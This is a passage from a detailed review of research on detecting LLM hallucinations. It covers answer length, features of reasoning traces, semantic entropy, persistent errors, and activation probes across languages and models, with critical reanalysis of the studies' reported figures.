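- *Long texts confuse the model.* They had the model write a section about a person's career after an earlier section of 100 to 500 words. The length of the earlier section made almost no difference.
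- *The model runs out of facts it knows well.* They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised the share of supported facts by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly runs out of reliable facts. At least for GPT-4o's biographies, this counts against the suggestion in *The Illusion of Progress* that false answers grow longer because early errors lead to more errors.

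Models that describe pictures show a similar pattern. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that three such models mentioned objects that weren't in the picture more often towards the end of long descriptions. The paper attributes this to the surrounding context rather than length itself. One would also expect this pattern if a model describes the obvious objects first and then has little left to report.

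### The chest X-ray study

The largest reported length gap in natural answers comes from *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026). Wang and Li gave 856 chest X-rays to six models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model received three requests per image: describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. A program compared the resulting 15,408 outputs with labels taken from radiologists' reports and counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations.

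Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters, while clean ones averaged 402. Using length to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of 0.782 overall and up to 0.908 for a single model. Wang and Li suggest using length to flag outputs for human review and give 745 characters as the best threshold.

Much of this gap comes from pooling answers to the three requests. Answers to the yes-or-no questions averaged 299 characters, and 21% to 65% were wrong, depending on the model. Suggested diagnoses averaged 1,876 characters, and 96.5% to 98.8% of those from the five models that write free text contained an error. A threshold of 745 characters therefore mostly separates yes-or-no answers from the rest.

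Wang and Li checked for this by calculating the AUROC within each type of request. It was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. In the last group, false answers were slightly shorter than true ones. This may be partly because Qwen2-VL gave fairly short answers to these questions and was wrong the most often.

The high AUROC for diagnoses can also be explained by one of the six models, BiomedCLIP, which selects findings from a fixed list instead of writing sentences. Its outputs average 128 characters, while the other models' diagnoses average 1,399 or more. It also made fewer errors on this request, and the published rates imply that it produced about two thirds of all the clean outputs. If all its outputs were shorter than those of the other models, and length were unrelated to errors within each model, the AUROC would still be about 0.77, close to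 the reported 0.789.

BiomedCLIP also affects the results for the shortest outputs. The shortest fifth of all outputs had a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 35% for the next fifth, and Wang and Li attribute the higher rate to BiomedCLIP. Making few claims gives short outputs fewer chances to be wrong, but they can easily miss a finding, so counting omissions as errors partly offsets this advantage.

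A fair test would compare the lengths of true and false outputs from one model in response to one type of request. The study gives results by model and by type of request, but not for each combination of the two.

### Padding when a model is unsure

Models sometimes answer in a whole sentence when asked for a name or number, which claim counts can't explain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this behavior verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They tested 14 models on five sets of questions with reference answers of no more than three words. They asked for the shortest possible answer, so they treated any answer of more than three tokens as wordy.

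Each answer's score was the share of the reference's words that it contained. Unlike ROUGE-L, this score does not penalise extra words and may reward them, since a model that lists several guesses has a better chance of including the right one. Still, wordy answers scored 12 percentage points lower on average than concise ones. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where concise answers scored 56% and wordy ones 28%.

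The researchers also read wordy answers that were at least partly wrong and found five kinds of padding:

- *Vagueness:* "It is very large", when the question asked for the size of a dataset and the answer was 3029.
- *Repeating the question:* "Pistacia has more species", when asked which of two plant genera has more.
- *Listing several answers:* "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes.
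- *Extra detail:* adding a sprinter's time when the question asked only for a name.
- *Extra formatting:* for example, unnecessary quotation marks.

These categories leave out fully correct answers, so they describe wordy errors but do not show whether wordy correct answers look different.

The models also tended to be more uncertain when their answers were wordy. Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation. When a model is confident, it gives the first word of the answer a high probability, writes it and stops. When it is unsure, no informative word has a high probability, so it may start with a safe word, such as one from the question. That word can't stand alone as an answer, so the model has to continue.

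This is the best evidence that uncertainty changes how models write short answers, but the comparison pools different questions, and hard questions could lead to both wordiness and errors. The gap also reversed in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. On questions about books and films, for example, wordy answers by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 45% and concise ones 36%. For Claude 3 Haiku, wordy answers scored 9 points higher on questions that required information from several documents.

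Wordy answers are also less common than the paper's abstract suggests. The 50.4% rate it reports for GPT-4 is GPT-4o's rate on one question set, and the model's average across all five sets was 29.4%. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current systems.

When the format fixes an answer's length, there is no padding, so length no longer distinguishes false answers from true ones. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had. It answered "23 episodes", and the reference answer was "24 episodes".

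### Checking a detector at equal lengths

If false answers are longer for several reasons, a new detector may just be measuring length in a complicated way. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) shows how to check for this in a small model, Qwen3-4B, that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software. A simulated user might ask for a flight to Sydney without giving a date. If the model books a flight for a date it made up, the researchers count this as a hallucination.

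In one study, researchers divided a language model's commands into four equal groups by length. They counted a command as faulty if it contained invented details or called the wrong software tool. The share of faulty commands rose from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest, with a slight dip in between. These rates imply an AUROC of about 0.59 for predicting faults from length alone. A detector that reads the model's activations scored between 0.955 and 0.980 within each group, so its success can't be due to length. However, faulty commands are a different kind of error from false statements about the world.

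## Does wrong reasoning look different from right reasoning?

Many models now write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text that works towards the final answer. A trace can run to thousands of words, so it has far more room for signs of error than a short factual answer. Traces that end in a wrong answer tend to be longer and contain more changes of direction than those that end in a right one. This is partly because models fail more often on hard problems, which take longer to work through anyway. Wrong reasoning also tends to be internally consistent, so a coherent argument is weak evidence that its conclusion is true.

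### Long traces and hard questions

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) studied two open models with 1.5 billion parameters each: a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which the paper calls R1-Distill, and DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill after further training on mathematics. Both models answered questions from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), ten times per question. The table shows the average number of tokens in a response.

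| Model | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

On MATH, wrong traces are on average more than twice as long as right ones. But these averages pool all questions, and the right and wrong traces come largely from different questions. DeepScaleR solved 5,354 of the 7,500 MATH questions in all ten attempts and 722 in none, so only the remaining 1,424 (19%) produced both right and wrong traces.

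Hard questions lengthen traces even when the model makes no mistake. On MATH questions that DeepScaleR and R1-Distill both solved every time, DeepScaleR's traces averaged 1,691 tokens. On questions that only DeepScaleR solved every time, its traces averaged 2,833. All of these traces end in the right answer, so errors can't explain the difference. The second group of questions is presumably harder.

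### Ten attempts at the same question

To hold difficulty constant, Su and colleagues ranked the ten traces for each question by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose slightly with length and then fell. It peaked at the second-shortest traces for R1-Distill on MATH and DeepScaleR on GSM8K, and at the fourth-shortest for R1-Distill on GSM8K. In the fourth combination, DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest traces were the most accurate.

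The longest attempts at a question are wrong more often than fairly short ones, so difficulty can't fully explain the gap. Su and colleagues suggest that the models overthink. Once a trace contains enough reasoning to reach the right answer, any further text may introduce mistakes. The comparison can't establish this, because the ten traces are separate attempts and not successive stages of one. Mistakes could also cause the extra length, if a model that has gone wrong gets stuck and writes more.

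Such data can easily suggest overthinking even when length has no effect on accuracy. They report that for about 10% of R1-Distill's questions, the second-longest trace was right and the longest was wrong, and they describe this as reasoning that went on too long. But if a model got a question right 80% of the time regardless of length, the same pattern would appear by chance in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2).

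Su and colleagues also trained models to prefer the shorter of two responses, whether or not it was correct. Average length fell by about 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without falling much. Much of the extra text was evidently unnecessary, but it probably wasn't causing a large share of the errors, since accuracy didn't clearly improve without it.

### Traces that run out of room

The ten-sample experiment limited each response to about 8,000 tokens. A trace that reached the limit before giving an answer counted as wrong, however good its reasoning. This could explain the whole gap in length between right and wrong traces on MATH. DeepScaleR's wrong traces averaged about 6,100 tokens there, as they would if about two thirds of them had stopped at the limit and the rest had been no longer than its right ones.

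An unfinished reasoning trace may contain no false conclusion. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from a model's work on a counting problem whose answer is 279. The model calculated "2304 − 2025 = 279", checked the result with another approach and got 279 again. It kept checking until it ran out of tokens and never gave a final answer, so a comparison of right and wrong traces counts this one as wrong.

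Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested a range of open models on six sets of mathematics and science problems, with a much higher limit of about 32,000 tokens. Responses close to the limit were almost always wrong. Unfinished traces are only part of the explanation, however, because longer responses were also more likely to be wrong among those that finished well below the limit. The trend was especially clear above 10,000 tokens.

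However, this analysis pools all six problem sets, which vary widely in difficulty. R1-Distill solved 85% of the problems in one set but only 22% of those in the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. Long responses probably come disproportionately from the AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues' analysis therefore largely removes the effect of the token limit but not that of difficulty, whereas Su and colleagues' ranking does the reverse.

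### The effect of a planted error

An experiment in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of an error from the effect of a hard question. The researchers took a model's explanation of a correct answer and deleted the sentences that stated the answer outright. They placed the remaining text at the start of a new trace, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. A second version was the same except that they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared.

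A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer 94.8% of the time with the correct beginning and 28.5% of the time with the altered number. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

The text was only a little longer after the false beginning than after the correct one. The DeepSeek model's average rose from 946 tokens to 1,120, an increase of 18%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 7,930 to 8,087, an increase of 2%. A false step can therefore lead to a wrong answer without making the trace much longer. The effect on length may differ for errors a model makes itself, since these may occur on problems that are already difficult for it.

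Liao and colleagues also examined natural errors, using problems that the models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. They cut each trace at the first "Alternatively" and made the model answer immediately. If that early answer was wrong, the full trace was about 40% less likely to reach the correct answer. Yet the models wrote a similar amount of further text whether the early answer was right or wrong. This again suggests that an early error does little by itself to lengthen the later reasoning.

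### Changes of mind

The length of a trace doesn't show what a model does with the extra words. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) looked for backtracking, in which a model retracts a conclusion, redoes a derivation or drops an approach. They generated 100 traces with Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then scored each line for backtracking. A line that quickly checked a calculation might score low, while one in which the model found a contradiction and abandoned its approach might score high. The researchers had no human labels to check these scores against.

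On the 2024 problems, the median length was 5,752 words for right traces and 14,898 for wrong ones. Because longer traces have more room for backtracking, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided every trace into 20 equal parts and compared the same part of right and wrong traces. In the last part, 4% to 5% of the lines in right traces were backtracks of at least medium severity, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. On the 2025 problems, the figures were about 3% for right traces and 13% to 15% for wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained more backtracking in most of the earlier parts.

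Backtracking early in a trace is not a sign that the trace is wrong, since the model still has time to correct a mistake it finds early. At medium severity, more than 90% of right traces and nearly all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in right traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

The large gap at the end of the traces is partly to be expected, because a model that has found a convincing answer spends its last lines writing it up, while one that hasn't may still be trying new ideas when it stops. Late backtracking may therefore indicate an unsolved problem more than a false argument. The main comparison also pools the 30 problems from each year, so harder problems contribute more of the wrong traces.

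The paper's title refers to bursts, groups of backtracks that occur within 500 words of each other. At medium severity, wrong traces on the 2024 problems had up to 4.8 bursts on average, and right traces had up to 1.9. But the wrong traces were also about 2.6 times as long. Dividing by the median lengths gives about one burst per 3,000 words in both groups, so the number of bursts adds little information beyond length.

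Filtering by length also worked well. On the 2024 problems, 73.2% of the traces were right. Discarding traces of more than 10,000 words removed 38.6% of them and raised accuracy among the rest to 82.9%. A filter based on bursts removed 47.4% of the traces but raised accuracy to only 77.8%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that the burst filter is better than a stricter limit of 8,000 words, which they say gives an accuracy of only 54.4% on the 2025 problems. That figure can't be the share of the remaining traces that were right. About 1,155 traces remained. About 970 traces, half of all the right ones, had at most 6,385 words of reasoning, and nearly all of those should have passed the filter. So more than 80% of the remaining traces must have been right.

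A problem with no remaining traces probably counted as a failure. With a limit of 2,000 words, the reported accuracies are 10.0% and 6.7%, which correspond to three and two problems out of 30. Length is therefore probably a better sign of a wrong trace than this comparison suggests.

### Repeated calculations at equal length

Lee and colleagues controlled for length more directly. They collected 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model, 32 for each of 30 AIME problems. They sorted these by word count into five equal groups and compared right and wrong traces within each group.

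The clearest difference was in recomputation, which a program measured by looking for numbers that appear at least three times in calculations. In the shortest group of traces, wrong ones had 14.6 instances of recomputation per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. In the next-shortest group, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. There was no such gap in the longest group. Wrong traces also contained more phrases that signal a contradiction, such as "can't be right", but these appeared less than once per 2,000 words.

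Right and wrong traces both contained about one hedging phrase, such as "wait" or "not sure", for every 200 words. But in the lesson transcripts that Ahtisham and colleagues studied, tentative words were more common in wrong explanations. Reasoning models seem to express doubt routinely, so a "wait" in a trace is little evidence of whether the answer will be right.

Traces of equal length may come from different problems. A trace will repeat the same numbers many times if the model tests possible solutions one by one, and so will a correct trace for a problem that involves a lot of arithmetic. If the model fails more often on problems it tackles by trial and error, wrong traces will contain more repeated numbers even if it never redoes a calculation. Comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem would settle this, and would often be possible with 32 traces per problem.

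The meaning of these signs also depends on how developers trained the model. Lee and colleagues trained the Nvidia model with a method that rewards the parts of a trace that lead to a correct intermediate answer and penalises those that lead away from one. The resulting model used 13% more contradiction phrases than the same model trained in a more standard way, but its average accuracy was slightly higher (59.4% versus 58.1%). It seems to have detected and corrected more of its own mistakes. A detector that treated "can't be right" as a sign of failure would therefore have scored the more accurate model lower.

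### A false step followed by plausible text

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where R1-Distill's reasoning went wrong on two mathematics contests. They split each reasoning trace into segments at the blank lines. A much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each segment introduced an error that prevented the right answer, and people checked its judgements.

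More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the traces had exactly one invalid segment. After the error, the model usually continued with long stretches of plausible reasoning consistent with its mistaken premise.

The errors appear early partly because of how much text follows them. If a model makes its first mistake in the 20th segment, that mistake is halfway through a 40-segment trace but only 20% of the way through a 100-segment one, even though the model worked correctly for 19 segments in both cases.

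Zhu and colleagues did find a sign of the error in the model's probabilities, which a reader can't see. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose sharply where the reasoning went wrong, and was higher on average in invalid segments than in valid ones. The researchers also had the model continue again from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so the model could have solved those problems from that point.

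The paper's longer examples show a different kind of failure, in which a model starts correctly and then abandons its work. In one, a model had to calculate the wavelength of light that a hydrogen atom emits when its electron drops from the 100th energy level to the 99th. It correctly got 4.49 centimetres but decided this was "impossibly long" for something as small as an atom. It rechecked the units, tried other constants and never gave a valid answer. In another example, a model set up a geometry problem correctly but gave up on its solution because the numbers were so large.

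Wrong reasoning traces can look quite different from one another. Some go from a false premise to a false answer without hesitation, while others reach a correct result, then doubt it and abandon it. A study that averages the two kinds may report more hesitation in wrong traces than in right ones, even though some of the most misleading wrong traces show none.

### Coherence in people and in models

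*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and models reason. It uses psychology research to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts. One is logical coherence, defined as consistency across the steps of an argument. This meaning is narrower than the coherence that Sui and colleagues measured in dialogue, which also depends on how well a reply fits the conversation.

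The study covers about 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud while working on problems from a set of 30 that the models also attempted. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on their own knowledge and abilities. Models' reasoning usually stayed highly coherent even when they got a problem wrong, so coherence separates right from wrong reasoning much less well in models than in people.

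People who get confused while thinking aloud may leave sentences unfinished, whereas models writing traces have learned to produce connected text. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore reflect the models' fluency and not the quality of the underlying reasoning. The result still matters to readers, because they have only the text to judge.

### Judging an argument by its flow

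Li and colleagues' findings suggest that treating a smooth argument as probably sound and a confused one as probably mistaken has some basis when a person is reasoning, but much less when a model is. Coherence only requires the steps to agree with one another, so every step after a false premise can agree with it and still lead to a wrong conclusion.

When Liao and colleagues planted errors, the two versions of the beginning differed only in a number, so a reader judging by flow would have had no reason to prefer either one. In the hydrogen example, by contrast, the correct result appears in a passage full of doubt, and the hesitant tone could lead a reader to dismiss it.

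Checking a few passages at random is also unlikely to help. If one segment of a 50-segment trace contains an error, a reader who checks five at random has a 10% chance of picking it. The other segments will look sound, even those that rely on the error, as long as they follow from what came before. It makes more sense to start with the assumptions and early calculations that everything else depends on, or to test the final answer independently.

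### From small open models to current systems

The detailed measurements of traces come mostly from open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The problems are mostly competition mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Wrong traces were longer there too, but by a smaller factor than on the AIME. For Qwen3-8B, the median length was 2,220 words for right traces and 3,468 for wrong ones.

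Better models make the comparison harder. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model in the same study, solved 93.3% of its 300 attempts at the 2024 AIME problems, which left only 20 wrong traces. Those were still longer, with a median of 26,563 words against 9,432 for the right ones. But as a model becomes more accurate, more of its remaining errors will tend to come from the hardest problems, which would produce long traces even when the model solved them.

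Training can also weaken or reverse a sign of error. When Su and colleagues trained models to prefer short responses, most of the reduction in length came from wrong responses. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger link between length and error in models trained with rewards for successful answers than in those trained to imitate examples. A length threshold that works for one model may therefore fail for its successor. The finding that wrong traces remain coherent has broader support because it comes from 18 models. It also fits the theoretical argument that training favours plausible text, whether or not it is true.

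Most of these signs can be checked only with access to the whole trace. A commercial system may show users a shortened version of its reasoning, a summary, or nothing at all. Readers can't reliably infer the length of the original from a short summary, which may also omit repeated calculations and abandoned attempts. The remaining explanation is tidy, but its coherence is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

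## Whether false answers change when the question is asked again

When asked the same question repeatedly, a model should vary its answer if it is guessing and repeat it if it has learned the fact. Comparing repeated answers detects errors fairly well. In the best-known test, semantic entropy picked out wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79. This method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. The model's activations and other models' answers can be used to detect some of those errors, though a probe trained on one model's activations is often useless on another model.

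### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy in three steps:

1. *Sample answers.* The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for an uncertain model to give different answers.
2. *Group them by meaning.* Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. GPT-3.5 makes this judgement with the question in view, because "Paris" implies nothing by itself but is a complete claim as an answer to a question about France's capital.
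3. *Compute the entropy.* If *p* is a group's share of the answers, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups.

This version needs only the text of the answers. A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question of when a bridge opened. If nine of them are 1932 and one is 1934, the semantic entropy is

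−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33.

If four are 1932, three are 1934, two are 1928 and one is 1940, it is

0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.28.

A detector with a threshold of 1 would flag the second set of answers and accept the first. But the score doesn't depend on which year is correct, so if the bridge opened in 1934, the first set still scores 0.33 even though nine of its ten answers are wrong.

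### How well variation predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic problems. For each question, they also generated one answer with almost no randomness, as the model's best attempt, and checked whether it was right. The semantic entropy of the ten other answers predicted errors in this one with an average AUROC of 0.790, ranging only from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes.

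Three rival methods did worse:

- Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping by meaning, scored 0.691. A model that varies only its phrasing then looks uncertain.
- A method called P(True) scored 0.698. It shows the model its own answers, asks whether the main one is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "True".
- A probe trained on the model's activations scored 0.687.

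The 0.790 score covers every kind of error, including errors that a model repeats, which semantic entropy can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower limit on how well the method detects the arbitrary errors it was designed to find.

Grouping answers by meaning can also make a model look uncertain when its answers agree. The researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the program put these in separate groups.

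Longer texts need an extra step, because a second biography of the same person may cover different events. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers compared these answers with the original claim. This comparison identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

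### Errors that survive rephrasing

In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work, Farquhar warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined what happens to errors when the wording of the question changes as well. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They combined the paraphrases with several instructions, such as "Output only the answer", and five settings for the randomness of the output. Each question then received one of three labels:

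- *Semantic illusion:* at least one variant produces the right answer. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark.
- *Confabulation:* every variant produces a wrong answer, and none produces an admission of doubt.
- *Expressed uncertainty:* no variant produces the right answer, but at least one produces an admission of doubt.

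Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that change from one try to the next, so "persistent error" is a clearer name for Kim and colleagues' second category. Even a persistent error need not be the same error each time. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday were all different and all wrong. If no rephrasing produced the right date or an admission of doubt, the case would count as a persistent error, yet semantic entropy would detect it easily. The two approaches therefore divide errors along different lines:

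| What the model does when asked again | Semantic entropy | Kim and colleagues' category |
|---|---|---|
| Gives varying answers, some of them right | High | Semantic illusion |
| Gives varying answers, all wrong | High | Persistent error |
| Repeats one wrong answer, but is right when the wording changes | Low | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats one wrong answer whatever the wording | Low | Persistent error |

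### The effect of allowing "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled the questions twice. The first time, all the instructions simply asked for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. These are the shares of wrongly answered questions in each category, with ten paraphrases per question:

| Category | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
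|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

An added instruction that allowed the model to express doubt removed almost all of the persistent errors. On most of these questions, the model had answered every variant wrongly without expressing doubt, but with the instruction it expressed doubt at least once. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training teaches models to guess without saying that they are guessing.

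A single admission of doubt among many attempts is enough to change the label, so the shift doesn't show that the models would usually admit ignorance if allowed to. The figures also cover only questions the models answered wrongly, so they don't measure how often the same instruction would make a model withhold a right answer.

Luck can affect the other boundary, between semantic illusions and persistent errors. Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as a sign that the model has access to the fact, but they give it 150 attempts per question (ten paraphrases, three instructions and five randomness settings). If a model picked one of 365 dates at random on each attempt, it would hit a person's birthday at least once 34% of the time. Real attempts vary much less, since some of the settings involve little or no randomness. On the median semantic illusion, Gemma also gave the right answer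 to 17% of the paraphrases and Llama to 13%, which is more than a single lucky hit. But a model guessing among six or seven plausible options could reach those rates without having learned the fact.

If only one paraphrase in six or seven produces the right answer, a user who rephrases the question several times and accepts the most common answer will usually get a wrong one. Variation in the answers is therefore more useful for detecting that an answer may be false than for finding the correct one.

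### Persistent errors and uncertainty-based detectors

Seven of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues tested detect errors by measuring uncertainty. The table shows the average share of wrong answers that these seven missed.

| Category | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Persistent error | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

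Under the first labelling, persistent errors were no harder to detect than semantic illusions. Under the second, few persistent errors remained, and the detectors missed half of them. The detectors gave their highest average scores to expressed uncertainty (0.57, compared with 0.42 for both other categories). Kim and colleagues conclude that methods presented as hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, which the paper does not define as hallucination.

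That conclusion needs a qualification, because the detectors received only the original question, never the variants. Most of the questions classed as "expressed uncertainty" under the second labelling (at least 30 of the 32 percentage points) were persistent errors under the first, so the model answered the original question without admitting doubt. In these cases the detectors were flagging false answers that gave a reader no warning, which is what a user would want from them.

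The miss rates support this reading. When persistent errors and expressions of uncertainty are combined, the detectors missed about 34% of them under the first labelling and 33% under the second, so the new instruction evidently split much the same answers into an easier group and a harder one. Detectors can often find signs of uncertainty in advance when the model would express it if invited to, but otherwise they do little better than chance at catching the error.

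The 50.4% is also imprecise because it averages seven methods whose miss rates have a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Some of them must have caught most of the remaining persistent errors and others hardly any. A low miss rate is useful only if the detector doesn't also flag many right answers, since a detector that flagged every answer would miss no errors.

Methods rarely correct persistent errors, even after detecting them. Uncertainty-based methods that also revise answers corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the persistent errors. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

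### What probabilities and activations add

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as producing one. Using token probabilities takes less computation, because the model already calculates a probability for every possible token before it writes one. A low probability for the chosen token may indicate a guess, but the probability can also be low because the same fact can be phrased in many ways.

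*CHORD* compares perplexity, semantic entropy and the model's own stated confidence on Llama 3.2 3B's output for seven kinds of task, from trivia to programming. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.64 and semantic entropy 0.70, while confidence stated in words scored only 0.53. These figures treat "I don't know" as a truthful answer.

Activations contain more information than the probabilities, which the model computes from them at the last step. Kim and colleagues compared three signs of uncertainty: doubt expressed in words, variation between answers, and activations or other internal measurements. Methods based on words were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting persistent errors. Internal methods were the best at detecting persistent errors, and they detected these better than semantic illusions.

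The internal methods' advantage plausibly comes from questions to which a model always gives the same wrong answer. Comparing answers can't detect these errors because the answers don't vary. A probe still could if the model's activations differ consistently between questions it gets right and those it gets wrong, as they might between familiar and unfamiliar names.

There is little evidence for this ranking, however. The comparison includes two methods based on words, four internal methods and three based on variation, with two methods counted in two groups each. One of those two belongs to both the group that did best on persistent errors and the group that did worst.

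### Probes in another language

Probes can pick up signs specific to their training examples, and the high scores in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison came mostly from falsehoods written on request. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on a model's answers in one language works in another. Six open models answered 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and their translations in Arabic, and GPT-4o labelled the answers.

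Their detector, a small neural network, used how the activations change from layer to layer, how the language model distributes its attention over earlier tokens, and token probabilities. The table gives its AUROC, which is best compared with that of other detectors tested on the same language.

| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
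|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Training the detector on the other language lowered the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.63 on Arabic answers and from 0.72 to 0.58 on English ones, but the effect varied widely between models. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, a detector trained on either language did worse than guessing on the other. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on the other language worked about as well as one trained on the language of the answers, which contradicts Alansari and colleagues' statement that transfer always reduces performance.

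One proposed explanation is that models trained on many languages represent them more similarly, so a sign of error in one language also applies in another. Aya, another multilingual model, fits this explanation in only one direction. Its English detector worked well on Arabic answers, but its Arabic detector was close to chance on English ones.

Activations were the most informative of the three kinds of measurement, and token probabilities were the least consistent. The models gave systematically lower probabilities to Arabic tokens, so the researchers had to rescale the measurements separately for each language. A probability threshold chosen for English would have flagged far too many Arabic answers.

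Alansari and colleagues also tested transfer between two Arabic question sets, TruthfulQA and the harder HalluScore. On Phi-4-mini's HalluScore answers, a detector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for one trained on HalluScore itself. They attribute the improvement to cleaner training examples. However, the comparison depends on very few true answers. The detector trained on HalluScore had the same F1, 97.77%, in all six runs. A detector that called every answer false would get this score if 197 of the 206 test answers were false, leaving only nine true ones.

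### Probes on another model

Probes transfer even less well to a different model. *CHORD* trained probes on one model's activations and tested them on another's, for five pairs of models. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Each model develops its own way of representing information during training, so the 500th number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the 500th in another's.

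The researchers then gave the probe the distances between the activations of different tokens in the same text, which depend less on how each model encodes information. This raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. Semantic entropy scored about 0.75 in the same comparison without any training, because it uses only the meaning of the answers.

The signs of error can also differ between models. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) studied attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave wrong answers, their attention was spread more widely over earlier tokens, whereas in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B each token tended to draw more on itself. A probe trained to detect the first pattern would therefore measure the wrong signal in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B.

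Detection was weakest on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models and the only one built for step-by-step reasoning. Jalilifard and colleagues suggest that its reasoning makes their attention measurements less informative. Labelling errors may also have contributed, since a manual check found that the automatic judge labelled 87% of Qwen's answers correctly, compared with 92% of Llama's.

### Certain and wrong about a fact the model can recall

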